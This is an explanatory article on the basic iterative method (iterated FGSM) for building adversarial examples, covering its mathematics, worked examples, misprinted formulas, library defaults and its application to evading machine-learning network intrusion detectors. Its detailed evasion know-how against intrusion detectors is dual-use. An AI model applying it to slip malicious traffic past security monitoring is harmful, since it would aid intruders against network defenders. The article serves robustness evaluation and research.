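# The basic iterative method (iterated FGSM): how it works and what it shows about image classifiers, intrusion detectors and connected devices

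## Background: adversarial examples, gradients and intrusion detectors

The basic iterative method (BIM), or iterated FGSM, is an algorithm that alters an input to a neural network so that the network gives a wrong answer. It repeats an older one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), in many small steps. Each step moves every number in the input slightly in the direction that raises the network's error, and a clipping operation then pulls back any number that is too far from its original value. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) introduced the method for photographs in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*.

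Researchers have since applied BIM and closely related methods to software that monitors computer networks for attacks. An intruder who fools such software can pass off malicious traffic as ordinary and avoid detection. But most of these experiments alter rows in a dataset rather than live traffic, and much of the disagreement about the method is over what success on a dataset implies for a working system.

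### Classifiers, loss and two gradients

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns one label from a fixed set. For an image, the numbers are brightness values. A colour picture 299 pixels square has 268,203 of them, three per pixel. A neural network computes its label through layers of weighted sums with a simple non-linear function between them, and training adjusts the weights. The last layer usually assigns a probability to each label, and the network returns the most probable one.

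Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is. Kurakin and colleagues use the common one, cross-entropy loss:

J(x, y) = −log p(y | x)

Here x is the input, y is its true label and p(y | x) is the probability that the network assigns to that label. The loss is about 0.1 when this probability is 0.9, 0.7 when it is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01. Raising the loss therefore means lowering the probability of the correct label. If that probability falls far enough, another label becomes more probable.

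The loss depends on the weights and on the input, so it has a gradient with respect to each. A gradient lists how fast the loss changes when each weight or input value rises slightly and the others stay fixed. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights to adjust them so that the loss falls, while the data stay fixed. An attacker leaves the trained weights alone and uses the gradient with respect to the input, written ∇ₓJ, to change the input so that the loss rises. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing the weight gradient, also gives the input gradient with little extra computation.

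If a three-pixel image has the input gradient (0.02, −0.005, 0.01), brightening the first pixel by one unit raises the loss by about 0.02, while brightening the second lowers it by about 0.005. An attacker who wants a higher loss brightens the first and third pixels and darkens the second. These figures hold only close to the starting image because the gradient changes as the image does, so BIM recomputes it at every step.

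### Adversarial examples and what the attacker knows

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model misclassify it. Random changes of the same size have far less effect. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, distorted handwritten digits until a small network got every one of them wrong. The distortion averaged about 0.06 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Random noise about sixteen times larger made the digits barely readable to a person, but classification accuracy was still 51%.

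An evasion attack changes the input to a model that has already been trained, whereas a poisoning attack corrupts the training data. An untargeted evasion attack aims for any wrong label, and a targeted one aims for a label the attacker has chosen. The choice matters when there are many labels. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Kurakin and colleagues found that untargeted attacks could produce uninteresting mistakes, such as confusing one breed of sled dog with another. They therefore also built a targeted version of BIM that steers each image towards the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability.

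Computing ∇ₓJ requires the model's parameters, and an attacker who has them has white-box access. Assuming this access is generous to the attacker. The main reason for doing so, according to the US standards institute, NIST (2025), is to test a system against the worst case. Black-box attackers have neither parameters nor gradients, though some can send the model inputs and observe its outputs.

An attacker without access to the target's gradients can train their own model, called a surrogate, and craft adversarial examples against it that may also fool the target. An example that fools both is said to transfer. Szegedy and colleagues found that examples made against one of their small digit-recognition networks fooled a second network only about 20% of the time, while examples made against the second fooled the first less than 7% of the time. Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and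 Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, tests transfer on network traffic, using a neural network as the surrogate and fourteen other detectors as targets.

The usual measure of an attack is the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs that the model misclassifies. Studies differ in which inputs they count. Suppose a classifier misclassifies 10 of 100 images before any attack, and the attack makes it misclassify 60 of the other 90. The success rate is 67% if only those 90 images count, and 70% if all 100 count and the first 10 stay misclassified. Alatawi counts altered attack records that a detector labels as normal. That figure has to be compared with a baseline, since the fifteen detectors in the study missed on average 13% of unaltered attack records.

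### Measuring the size of a change

"Slightly" needs a number. BIM uses the L∞ norm (also called the max norm), which is the largest change to any single entry:

‖η‖∞ = maxᵢ |ηᵢ|

where η is the list of changes. The perturbation budget ε is the most that any entry may move, and the ε-ball is the set of all inputs within that distance of the original.

The three-pixel image has brightness values of 120, 250 and 3 on a scale from 0 to 255. With ε = 8, each pixel can change by at most 8, so the first can range from 112 to 128. The second would range from 242 to 258 and the third from −5 to 11, but brightness can't go below 0 or above 255, so their actual ranges are 242 to 255 and 0 to 11. The set of allowed images is called the ε-ball, although it is a box. The image (128, 242, 11) is at one of its corners because every pixel has changed by 8. The image (129, 250, 3) is outside the box because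 its first pixel has changed by 9, even though the other two are unchanged. In straight-line distance, the corner image is farther from the original (13.9) than the image outside the box (9).

A value of ε means little without its scale. An ε of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale is about 0.03 when pixels run from 0 to 1. Kurakin and colleagues kept most of their experiments to ε of 16 or less on the 0 to 255 scale, where people notice faint noise at most. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, allowed 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale for handwritten digits, or about 64 out of 255. This change is large, but the digits are almost pure black and white and stay legible.

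The same paper explains why an attacker can change a model's output so much even when the change to each pixel is limited. A linear model multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. The most damaging change allowed moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. If the weights have average magnitude m, this shifts the total by εmn. With ε = 0.03 and m = 0.01, the shift is 0.0009 for three inputs and about 80 for 268,203 inputs, although no input moves by more than 0.03 in either case. Random noise doesn't have this effect because its contributions to the total tend to cancel.

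Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen to them. The arithmetic is sound for linear models, but researchers dispute whether it extends to deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks are markedly less linear along the direction of an FGSM step than along a random direction.

### Where the method came from

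Attacks of this kind are older than deep learning. NIST traces them to work in 1988 and to demonstrations in 2004 against linear spam filters. Szegedy and colleagues brought them to deep networks in 2013 and coined the term "adversarial examples". For each image, they used a general-purpose optimisation routine called L-BFGS to search for the smallest change that would produce a chosen label. They got AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, to label a series of unrelated pictures as ostriches. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues replaced this slow search with FGSM, a single step that needs one gradient computation, and raised a simple digit classifier's error rate to 99.9%. Two years later Kurakin and colleagues introduced the basic iterative method, which repeats that step at a much smaller size and clips the image after each repetition. They also printed their altered images and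 photographed them to test whether the photographs would still be misclassified.

### How an intrusion detector labels traffic

Radack (2007), in *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems*, defines an intrusion detection system as software that automatically monitors a computer or network for signs of possible security incidents. Some systems run on a single machine and inspect its logs and files. Others inspect network traffic, and these are the usual targets in research on BIM. Traditional detectors compare traffic with a list of known attack signatures, so they can miss new attacks. Detectors based on machine learning can catch new attacks, but Ibitoye, Abou-Khamis and colleagues (2019), in *The Threat of Adversarial Attacks Against Machine Learning in Network Security*, note that these detectors tend to raise many false alarms.

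A learned detector seldom works on raw traffic. Computers exchange data in packets, each with a header that gives its source, destination and other delivery details. Monitoring software groups the packets into flows. The internet standard, *Specification of the IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX) Protocol* (Claise, Trammell and Aitken, 2013), defines a flow as a set of packets that pass an observation point during some time interval and share certain properties. These are traditionally the source and destination addresses, the source and destination ports, and the transport protocol. A flow record is a row of statistics that summarises one flow. These statistics can come from the headers alone, which is convenient because the packets' contents are often encrypted (*Towards a Standard Feature Set for Network Intrusion Detection System Datasets*, 2021).

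If a security camera contacts a server, sends 10 packets and receives 12 back over two seconds, its flow record might give a duration of 2 seconds, a forward count of 10, a backward count of 12 and a rate of 11 packets per second, along with packet lengths and the gaps between packets. Research datasets consist of many such records. *Towards the Development of Realistic Botnet Dataset in the Internet of Things* (2018) describes how researchers built BoT-IoT, a dataset of simulated smart-device traffic. They captured normal and attack packets on a virtual network and converted them to flow records with a tool called Argus.

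The numbers then need a common scale, because features with large values would otherwise outweigh the rest. Alatawi uses min-max scaling, which maps each feature's smallest value to 0 and its largest to 1. In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) subtract each feature's mean and divide by its standard deviation.

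The network takes the scaled row and labels it much as an image classifier labels a picture. Alatawi's surrogate is a small network of this kind, with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units and two outputs, normal and attack. Raj and colleagues use about 1.23 million flow records from smart devices and twelve labels, one for benign traffic and eleven for types of attack.

A detector can err by raising a false alarm or by missing an attack, and accuracy counts both errors together. Almost 82% of the records in Alatawi's data are normal, so a detector that labelled every record normal would be nearly 82% accurate while detecting no attacks.

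### When the input is a row of measurements

The mathematics of BIM applies unchanged to flow records, but several of the assumptions behind it do not hold. In an image, ε means the same thing for every pixel, whereas in a flow record its meaning depends on the feature and how it is scaled. If flow durations in a dataset range from 0 to 100 seconds with a standard deviation of 5, an ε of 0.1 allows a change of 10 seconds under min-max scaling but only half a second under the scaling that Raj and colleagues use. The same ε in two studies can therefore correspond to attacks of very different strength.

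Flow records also contain few values. Raj and colleagues use 30 features, whereas a photograph has hundreds of thousands of values, so there are far fewer tiny changes to add up. An attack on so few values has to rely on larger changes, or on a model that is very sensitive to some of the values.

The features also depend on one another. If an attack stretches the camera's flow from 2 seconds to 2.5 but leaves the rate at 11 packets per second, the record is inconsistent, because 22 packets in 2.5 seconds is 8.8 per second. Categories cause a different problem, because many detectors give each possible protocol or service its own column, with a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others. *From Flows to Words* (2025) does this with UNSW-NB15, a common traffic dataset, and turns 39 numeric and 3 categorical columns into about 194 numbers, so roughly four in five of the inputs are on-off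 flags. A small gradient step can make a flow 95% one protocol and 5% another, which is impossible in real traffic. Raj and colleagues instead replace categories with code numbers, including the flow's identifier, so an attack that can change all 30 of their features could change which connection a record refers to.

Ibitoye and colleagues distinguish between feature space, the numbers that the model takes in, and problem space, the real objects behind them. For a digital image the two are nearly the same, since changing the pixel values creates a new image. Changing a flow record only creates a new row of numbers, which real traffic may or may not be able to produce. The original reason for limiting ε, to keep the change invisible to a person, also doesn't apply to flow records, because nobody judges them by eye. An intruder instead needs the attack to still work after the change.

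An intruder also has a narrower goal, which is to make malicious traffic pass as benign, and has little use for the reverse. If the detector has only two labels, any error on an attack record achieves this, so there is little difference between targeted and untargeted attacks. The difference matters with twelve labels, because an untargeted attack might only make the detector mistake a port scan for an operating-system scan. This lowers its measured accuracy, but it still raises an alarm.

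## The algorithm step by step

BIM repeats the FGSM step and limits the total change to the input. The step has a short derivation that relies on one approximation, which is also why BIM repeats the step.

### One step: FGSM

An attacker adds a change η to the input x and wants the highest possible loss, with no entry of η larger than ε in either direction. Finding the best η exactly is hard for a neural network, because the loss bends in complicated ways as x changes. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore replaced the loss with its straight-line approximation at x:

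J(x + η, y) ≈ J(x, y) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ

Here g is the input gradient ∇ₓJ(x, y). The first term does not depend on η, and each of the others contains only one entry of η, so the attacker can choose the entries one at a time. The product gᵢηᵢ is largest when ηᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and uses the whole budget, which makes the product ε|gᵢ|. Doing this for every entry gives FGSM:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

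The sign function returns +1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. Zhang (2025) proves in *Adversarial Attacks*, a university lecture, that no other change within the budget raises the approximated loss more. The proof uses Hölder's inequality: the sum of the entry-by-entry products of two lists can't exceed the largest absolute entry of one list times the sum of the absolute entries of the other.

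The three-pixel image from the background section has brightness values (120, 250, 3) and gradient (0.02, −0.005, 0.01). With ε = 8, FGSM changes it by (+8, −8, +8) and produces (128, 242, 11), a corner of the box. The predicted rise in the loss is 8 × 0.035 = 0.28. The second pixel moves as far as the first, although its slope is only a quarter as steep. An L∞ budget lets each pixel change by up to ε regardless of the others, so moving every pixel the full 8 gives the largest predicted rise.

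For logistic regression, a model that turns one weighted sum into a probability, FGSM finds the exact worst change in the box. The loss always rises as the sum moves in the wrong direction, and FGSM moves it as far that way as the box allows. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

For deep networks, FGSM is only an approximation, though often a good enough one. It made GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, label a panda as a gibbon with ε = 0.007, about the smallest brightness difference an 8-bit image can store. But many networks consist of linear pieces joined at angles, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* reports that an ordinary input and its FGSM counterpart lie on different pieces. The gradient at the start of the step then no longer describes the loss at the end.

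### Repeating the step and clipping the result

BIM takes a shorter step of size α, recomputes the gradient at the new point and steps again. Kurakin and colleagues write it as:

X₀ = X

X_{N+1} = Clip_{X,ε}{ X_N + α · sign(∇ₓJ(X_N, y)) }

X is the original image, X_N the image after N steps and y the true label. The clipping function works on each colour value of each pixel separately. If X′ is the value after a step and X the original value, then:

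Clip_{X,ε}{X′} = min{ 255, X + ε, max{ 0, X − ε, X′ } }

The inner part raises X′ if it has fallen below 0 or below X − ε. The outer part lowers X′ if it has risen above 255 or above X + ε. With ε = 8, a pixel that started at 120 and has reached 129 goes back to 128. A pixel that started at 250 and has reached 256 goes back to 255, and one that started at 3 and has fallen to −1 goes back to 0. Both limits depend on the original image rather than the previous step, so the total change stays within ε however many steps the attack takes.

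Clipping is the same operation as projection onto the box, which means moving a point to the nearest point inside. The squared distance from X′ to a candidate point Z is

(Z₁ − X′₁)² + (Z₂ − X′₂)² + … + (Zₙ − X′ₙ)²

In a box, each Zᵢ has its own interval, independent of the others, so the sum is smallest when each square is smallest. The clipping formula achieves this by leaving X′ᵢ unchanged if it already lies in its interval and otherwise moving it to the nearer end. Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, define projection as this nearest point and note the same equivalence between projection and clipping.

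FGSM moves every pixel with a non-zero slope by the full ε, unless the pixel reaches black or white first, while BIM can change each pixel by any amount up to ε. *Unveiling and Mitigating Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Iterative Optimizers* (2025) identifies this freedom as the main difference between the two methods, since it lets the attack explore more of the input space.

### Step size and number of steps

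Kurakin and colleagues set α = 1, so each step changes a pixel by one brightness level out of 255 and every pixel stays a whole number. They ran min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) iterations:

| ε | ε + 4 | 1.25ε | Iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 16 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 32 | 36 | 40 | 36 |

The two expressions are equal at ε = 16. Below that, the rule gives a quarter more steps than it takes to move a pixel to the edge of the box, and above that, it gives four extra steps. The rule is a heuristic meant to let images reach the edge while keeping the amount of computation manageable. Each iteration requires a new gradient, so BIM at ε = 16 takes about twenty times as much computation as FGSM.

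The spare steps matter because a pixel doesn't always move in the same direction. Each step the wrong way uses up two, because another step has to undo it. At ε = 4, one early step the wrong way leaves a pixel one level short of the edge. At ε = 8, a pixel can take one wrong step and still reach the edge, and at ε = 16 and 32 it can take two.

For other step sizes, the attack needs at least ε/α steps to reach the edge. Villalba (2020), in *Source code for hyperion.torch.adv_attacks.iter_fgsm_attack*, sets the number of iterations to 1.25ε/α, which extends the rule to any scale. If the number of steps times α is less than ε, the attack cannot reach the edge, and the ε that a study reports overstates the attack's strength.

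The algorithm runs for the chosen number of steps, without checking whether the attack has succeeded, and returns the last image. Kurakin and colleagues stress that none of their methods guarantees a misclassification.

### A worked example with two features

The smallest case in which BIM and FGSM part ways has two features. Suppose a model reads x₁ and x₂, and the attack succeeds when this score is positive:

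m = −0.6 + x₁ + 0.2x₂ − x₁x₂

The model gives the correct label the probability 1/(1 + eᵐ), so the loss is ln(1 + eᵐ). The loss rises whenever m rises, which means that its gradient has the same signs as the gradient of m:

slope in x₁ = 1 − x₂

slope in x₂ = 0.2 − x₁

The input starts at (0, 0), where m = −0.6, and the budget is ε = 1. The slopes there are 1 and 0.2, both positive, so FGSM raises both features by 1, to (1, 1). The straight-line approximation gives m = −0.6 + 1 + 0.2 = 0.6, so the attack should succeed. But the approximation leaves out the product x₁x₂, which is 0 at the start and 1 at the end. The true value is m = −0.4, so the attack fails, even though the loss has risen from 0.44 to 0.51.

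BIM with α = 0.25 takes this path:

| Step | Slopes before the step | Point before clipping | Point after clipping | m | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | (0, 0) | −0.60 | 0.44 |
| 1 | (1, 0.2) | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) | −0.36 | 0.53 |
| 2 | (0.75, −0.05) | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) | −0.10 | 0.64 |
| 3 | (1, −0.3) | (0.75, −0.25) | (0.75, −0.25) | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| 4 | (1.25, −0.55) | (1, −0.5) | (1, −0.5) | 0.80 | 1.17 |
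| 5 | (1.5, −0.8) | (1.25, −0.75) | (1, −0.75) | 1.00 | 1.31 |
| 6 | (1.75, −0.8) | (1.25, −1) | (1, −1) | 1.20 | 1.46 |

The attack succeeds at step 3. Clipping first takes effect at step 5, when the update would move x₁ past 1. After step 6 the point stays at (1, −1), where m is highest in the box.

The x₂ component of the gradient changes sign. It equals 0.2 − x₁, so raising x₂ helps the attacker only while x₁ is below 0.2. Above that, the product term subtracts more than the 0.2x₂ term adds. The first step raises x₁ to 0.25, which makes the x₂ component −0.05, so BIM lowers x₂ from then on. FGSM uses only the gradient at (0, 0), so it raises x₂ all the way to 1.

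A smaller FGSM step would not have helped. Nicolae and colleagues describe a version of FGSM that tries larger and larger values of ε until one works, always along the direction computed at the original input. Here that direction is the diagonal, where both features equal t and m = −0.6 + 1.2t − t². Along it, m peaks at −0.24, when t = 0.6. The attack has to change direction to succeed, which requires a new gradient.

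The range of values the data can take also affects the result. If x₂ were a packet count that could not go below 0, clipping would hold it at 0 from step 3 onwards. The attack would still succeed at step 3, with m = 0.15, but it would stop improving at (1, 0), where m = 0.4.

### Aiming at a chosen label

The targeted form of BIM lowers the loss for a label that the attacker has picked, instead of raising the loss for the true one. The label changes and the plus sign becomes a minus:

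X_{N+1} = Clip_{X,ε}{ X_N − α · sign(∇ₓJ(X_N, y_target)) }

A lower loss means a higher probability for the target label. In Kurakin and colleagues' least-likely-class variant, y_target is the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability for the original image, while α and the number of steps stay the same. For a good classifier, this label is usually very different from the true one, so a successful attack might make it label a dog as an aeroplane. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes the untargeted attack as undoing the network's training and the targeted attack as training it on the image with a wrong label, except that the attacks change the image instead of the weights.

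When a classifier has only two labels, the targeted and untargeted attacks are identical. The two probabilities add up to 1, so any change that lowers one raises the other, and the two formulas give the same sign for every feature at every step. If a study runs both forms of BIM on the same attack records against an intrusion detector that outputs only "normal" or "attack", the second run therefore repeats the first.

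### The L2 version

Some studies limit the straight-line length of the change, the L2 norm, instead of its largest entry. All the features then share one budget, and the best use of it on the approximated loss is to move along the gradient itself:

η = ε · ∇ₓJ / ‖∇ₓJ‖₂

According to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, Kurakin and colleagues named this one-step form "Fast Gradient L2". The iterated version uses α in place of ε for each step. If the total change is longer than ε, the attack multiplies it by ε divided by its length, which shortens it to ε without changing its direction. It does not clip each entry, because that would not give the nearest point in the L2 ball.

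For the three-pixel gradient (0.02, −0.005, 0.01), an L2 step of length 8 is about (7.0, −1.7, 3.5), so the pixel with the largest gradient gets most of the change. The corner that FGSM reached is at an L2 distance of 13.9 from the original. An L2 step of that length has a predicted gain of 0.32, against FGSM's 0.28, but it moves the first pixel by 12, well outside an L∞ budget of 8. Values of ε from L2 and L∞ studies are therefore not comparable.

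### Misprinted formulas

Several papers print ε where α belongs. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017) does so in both the untargeted and the least-likely-class formulas. *One Noise to Rule Them All* (2024) and *Design of secure and robust cognitive system for malware detection* (2022) do so in the untargeted formula.

Taken literally, the formula makes every step as long as the whole budget. The first step is then plain FGSM. After that, a feature whose gradient sign has not changed stays at the edge of its interval, and one whose gradient sign has flipped goes back to its original value. Each feature can take only three values, the original and the two ends, so the attack misses any adversarial example that lies between them. It may still work, as in the two-feature example, where it goes from (1, 1) to (1, 0), with m = 0.4, and succeeds one step sooner than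 BIM with α = 0.25.

*Design of secure and robust cognitive system for malware detection* describes the method as applying the perturbation many times "with small ε". A reader who follows this could make the opposite mistake and use the small step size as the bound on the total perturbation too, which shrinks the box to the length of one step. With both values set to 0.25, the two-feature attack gets stuck at (0.25, −0.25) with m = −0.34 and never succeeds.

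*Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) explains BIM correctly in words, but its formula contains a different error. It clips the step and adds it to the original input each time, so the steps never accumulate and the attack again stalls at (0.25, −0.25). A misprint doesn't prove that a paper's code was wrong, but anyone who writes the attack from the printed formula would get a much weaker one and overestimate the robustness of the model under test.

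### One attack, several names

BIM is also called iterative FGSM, I-FGSM or IFGSM, and *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* also calls it the iterative gradient sign method. The least-likely-class variant is called ILCM, ILLC or ILLCM. Kurakin and colleagues presented the untargeted method first and the least-likely-class method as a separate one, although Nicolae and colleagues state that the original BIM aimed at the least likely class.

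The name projected gradient descent (PGD) causes more confusion because it is also a general optimisation term for taking gradient steps and projecting back into an allowed region, which describes BIM too. According to *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018), Madry and colleagues, who introduced PGD as an attack in 2017, regarded BIM as essentially projected gradient descent on the negative loss. Descending on the negative loss is the same as climbing on the loss. Madry and colleagues added random starting points in the ε-ball, which give the attack several chances to avoid a bad path.

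Some sources distinguish BIM from PGD differently. Zhang's lecture gives BIM without any clipping and presents clipping and the random start as PGD's improvements. Nicolae and colleagues also name projection as the main difference, even though they have just described BIM as projecting its result back into the ball. The 2016 formula for BIM clips after every step, so the random start is the only one of these differences that is real.

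### How the software libraries run it

Many experimenters call BIM from a library, so the library's default settings can determine how strong their attack is. Three widely available libraries are CleverHans, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART, originally from IBM) and Torchattacks. The CleverHans settings below come from its older version for TensorFlow.

| Library | ε | α | Iterations | Steps needed to reach the edge |
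|---|---|---|---|---|
| CleverHans | 0.3 | 0.05 | 10 | 6 |
| ART | 0.3 | 0.1 | 100 | 3 |
| Torchattacks | 8/255 (0.031) | 2/255 (0.008) | 10 | 4 |

On a scale from 0 to 1, the default budget in the first two libraries is almost ten times the default in Torchattacks. An ε of 0.3 is about 77 brightness levels out of 255, which is close to what Goodfellow and colleagues allowed on handwritten digits and far above what Kurakin and colleagues allowed in most of their work on photographs.

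CleverHans uses the same code for BIM and the attack of Madry and colleagues, running BIM when the random start is off and the other attack when it is on. CleverHans' *attacks module* lists the two as variants of the same parent class. The code rejects an α larger than ε. It clips to the range of the data only if the user supplies the limits, which are unset by default. Missing clipping is easy to notice with images, but on flow records the attack could produce negative packet counts without warning.

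The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) also treats BIM as a special case of PGD. Its current documentation, *art.attacks.evasion*, gives PGD the same default ε, α and number of iterations as BIM, and sets the number of random starts to zero. With these defaults and the default L∞ norm, the two attacks are the same. A study that compares "BIM" with "PGD" in ART without changing the settings therefore compares an attack with itself, and its results can't show whether a random start helps. ART has two options that suit flow records: the user can give each feature its own ε, and the PGD code accepts a mask that marks features the attack must leave alone, such as the flags for the protocol.

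Torchattacks follows the 2016 paper most closely. If the user sets the number of steps to 0, the library converts ε to brightness levels and applies the min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) rule. The rule assumes α = 1 level, but the library's default is 2. The example in the library's paper, *Torchattacks* (2020), uses ε = 4/255, α = 1/255 and four steps, one fewer than the 2016 rule gives. With these settings, a pixel reaches the edge of the ε range only if it moves in the same direction at every step.

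Torchattacks requires inputs between 0 and 1, and its clipping code depends on this. Some researchers scale flow records to a mean of zero, which puts many values below 0 and some above 1. On such data, the attack would no longer be BIM, because the clipping code would reduce every value above 1 to 1, however small ε is, and raise any value below −ε by the full ε, whatever the gradient.

The libraries also differ in which label they attack. Torchattacks takes the labels from the user. CleverHans and ART use the model's prediction if the user gives no label, and their documentation recommends this for untargeted attacks to avoid "label leaking", in which the change to the input reveals the correct label. The choice makes no difference for an input that the model classifies correctly. If the model misclassifies the input, an attack on the predicted label pushes the input away from that wrong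 label and may correct the mistake.

A fourth library, Foolbox, has an option that searches over ε and α while keeping their ratio constant (*Gradient-based attacks*). The ε that the user enters is then only a starting value, and the final change may be larger or smaller than that value. Papernot and colleagues ask researchers to report the library's version number, the attack and every parameter value, because high accuracy under attack can come from a robust model or from a weak implementation of the attack.

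## Why small steps help, and where they get stuck

BIM is one way of attacking a constrained maximisation problem, in which δ is the change to the input:

maximise J(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, described FGSM and its iterated versions as more or less thorough attempts to find the highest loss in the box. If the correct label still ranks first at the point of highest loss, no allowed change can fool the model. But an attack only gives the loss at the point where it stopped, which may not be the highest. It can therefore prove that an adversarial example exists, but its failure doesn't rule one out.

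### Steepest ascent on a curved loss

Like FGSM, each BIM step maximizes a linear approximation of the loss within a box, but this box is smaller and extends only α in each direction from the current point. Stepping by the sign of the gradient raises the approximation as much as the box allows, so each step is steepest ascent under the L∞ norm.

On a smooth loss, the predicted gain grows in proportion to the step length, but the prediction error grows with the square of that length. A step of ε/10 therefore has about a hundredth of the error of a full FGSM step, and ten such steps together have about a tenth. In the two-feature example, the product term that made FGSM fail was 1 after the full step but only 0.06 after BIM's first step, which was a quarter as long. In a network built from linear pieces, the error comes from crossing the boundaries between pieces, and a short step crosses fewer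 of them before BIM recomputes the gradient.

BIM is not guaranteed to find the maximum. A network's loss can have many peaks inside the box, and the gradient only describes the slope at one point. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) points out that checking that no point in the box fools the model is computationally intractable in general. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (Tao, Long and colleagues, 2025) cites simple convex problems on which sign steps do not converge, even though such problems have no false optima.

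### Is the sign needed?

The sign function discards how steep each slope is. With two features it leaves only eight directions to move in, according to *Adaptive Perturbation for Adversarial Attack* (2021), whereas a gradient can point anywhere. *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* (2021) measures the distortion as the angle θ between the sign step and the gradient g. For a gradient with n entries, none of them zero:

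cos θ = ‖g‖₁ / (√n · ‖g‖₂)

For the three-pixel gradient (0.02, −0.005, 0.01), the angle between the gradient and its sign vector is about 28 degrees. This difference in direction is an advantage for a single step under an L∞ budget, although both papers treat it as a defect. With a budget of 8, the longest step along the gradient is (8, −2, 4), which has a predicted gain of 0.21, compared with 0.28 for the sign step. Any harm from using the sign therefore has to build up over several steps.

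Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking PGD Attack*, tested this on an image classifier trained to resist attacks. The images came from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and ε was 8/255. The table gives the classifier's accuracy under attack, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

| Update rule | Accuracy after 1 step | Accuracy after 7 steps | Pixels at the edge after 7 steps |
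|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the gradient (PGD) | 65.5% | 43.2% | 86.9% |
| Raw gradient | 58.7% | 44.5% | 59.1% |
| Raw gradient with an unclipped total | 55.7% | 42.9% | 70.6% |

The first-step comparison favors the raw gradient because PGD started from a random point, while the other two methods started from the original image. By the fourth step, PGD had overtaken the plain raw-gradient version, which left many pixels close to their original values. Yang and colleagues also blamed clipping, which discards the size of any step that crosses the edge. Their method keeps an unclipped running total of the steps. It clips only a copy, which it uses to compute the next gradient and produce the final image.

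Using the raw gradient instead of its sign matched or beat PGD in all 19 combinations of model and budget, but never by more than 1.2 percentage points, so the sign is not essential. Taking the sign does make α much easier to choose, because it puts α in the same units as ε. Yang and colleagues tried step sizes from 0.2ε to 2ε for PGD, but had to search from 1 to beyond 30,000 for the raw gradient.

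### Zero gradients

BIM takes a full step even when the gradient is very small, because the sign function discards the gradient's size. But if the gradient at the original input is exactly zero, its sign is also zero, so the input doesn't change and the next iteration computes the same zero gradient. BIM then returns the original input, however many iterations it runs and however large ε is.

This can happen when a model is very confident. A network first computes a raw score for each label, called a logit, and then converts the logits to probabilities. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the gradient of the cross-entropy loss in terms of the logits z and the probabilities p:

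∇ₓJ = (p_y − 1)∇ₓz_y + Σ pᵢ∇ₓzᵢ, summed over the wrong labels i

As p_y approaches 1, both parts shrink towards zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, p_y rounds to exactly 1 once the correct logit leads by about 17, and the first part becomes zero. The second part remains nonzero until the wrong labels' probabilities also round to zero, at a lead of roughly 90 to 100. Between those leads, BIM still moves, but the gradient it follows lacks the first part. Yu, Xu and Su (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, identify rounding and underflow, where a number too small to store becomes zero, as key causes of these gradient errors, and conclude that attacks using cross-entropy often overestimate robustness.

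Croce and Hein showed the effect on a published CIFAR-10 defence. They divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, which leaves every predicted label unchanged, and ran 100 iterations of PGD each time. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack was ineffective. Dividing the logits restored the gradient, so the attack measured the model's robustness much more accurately.

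They also proposed a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

The numerator compares the correct label's score with the highest score among the other labels, and the denominator cancels any rescaling of the scores. This loss needs at least three labels, so it doesn't work as written for an intrusion detector that outputs only "normal" or "attack".

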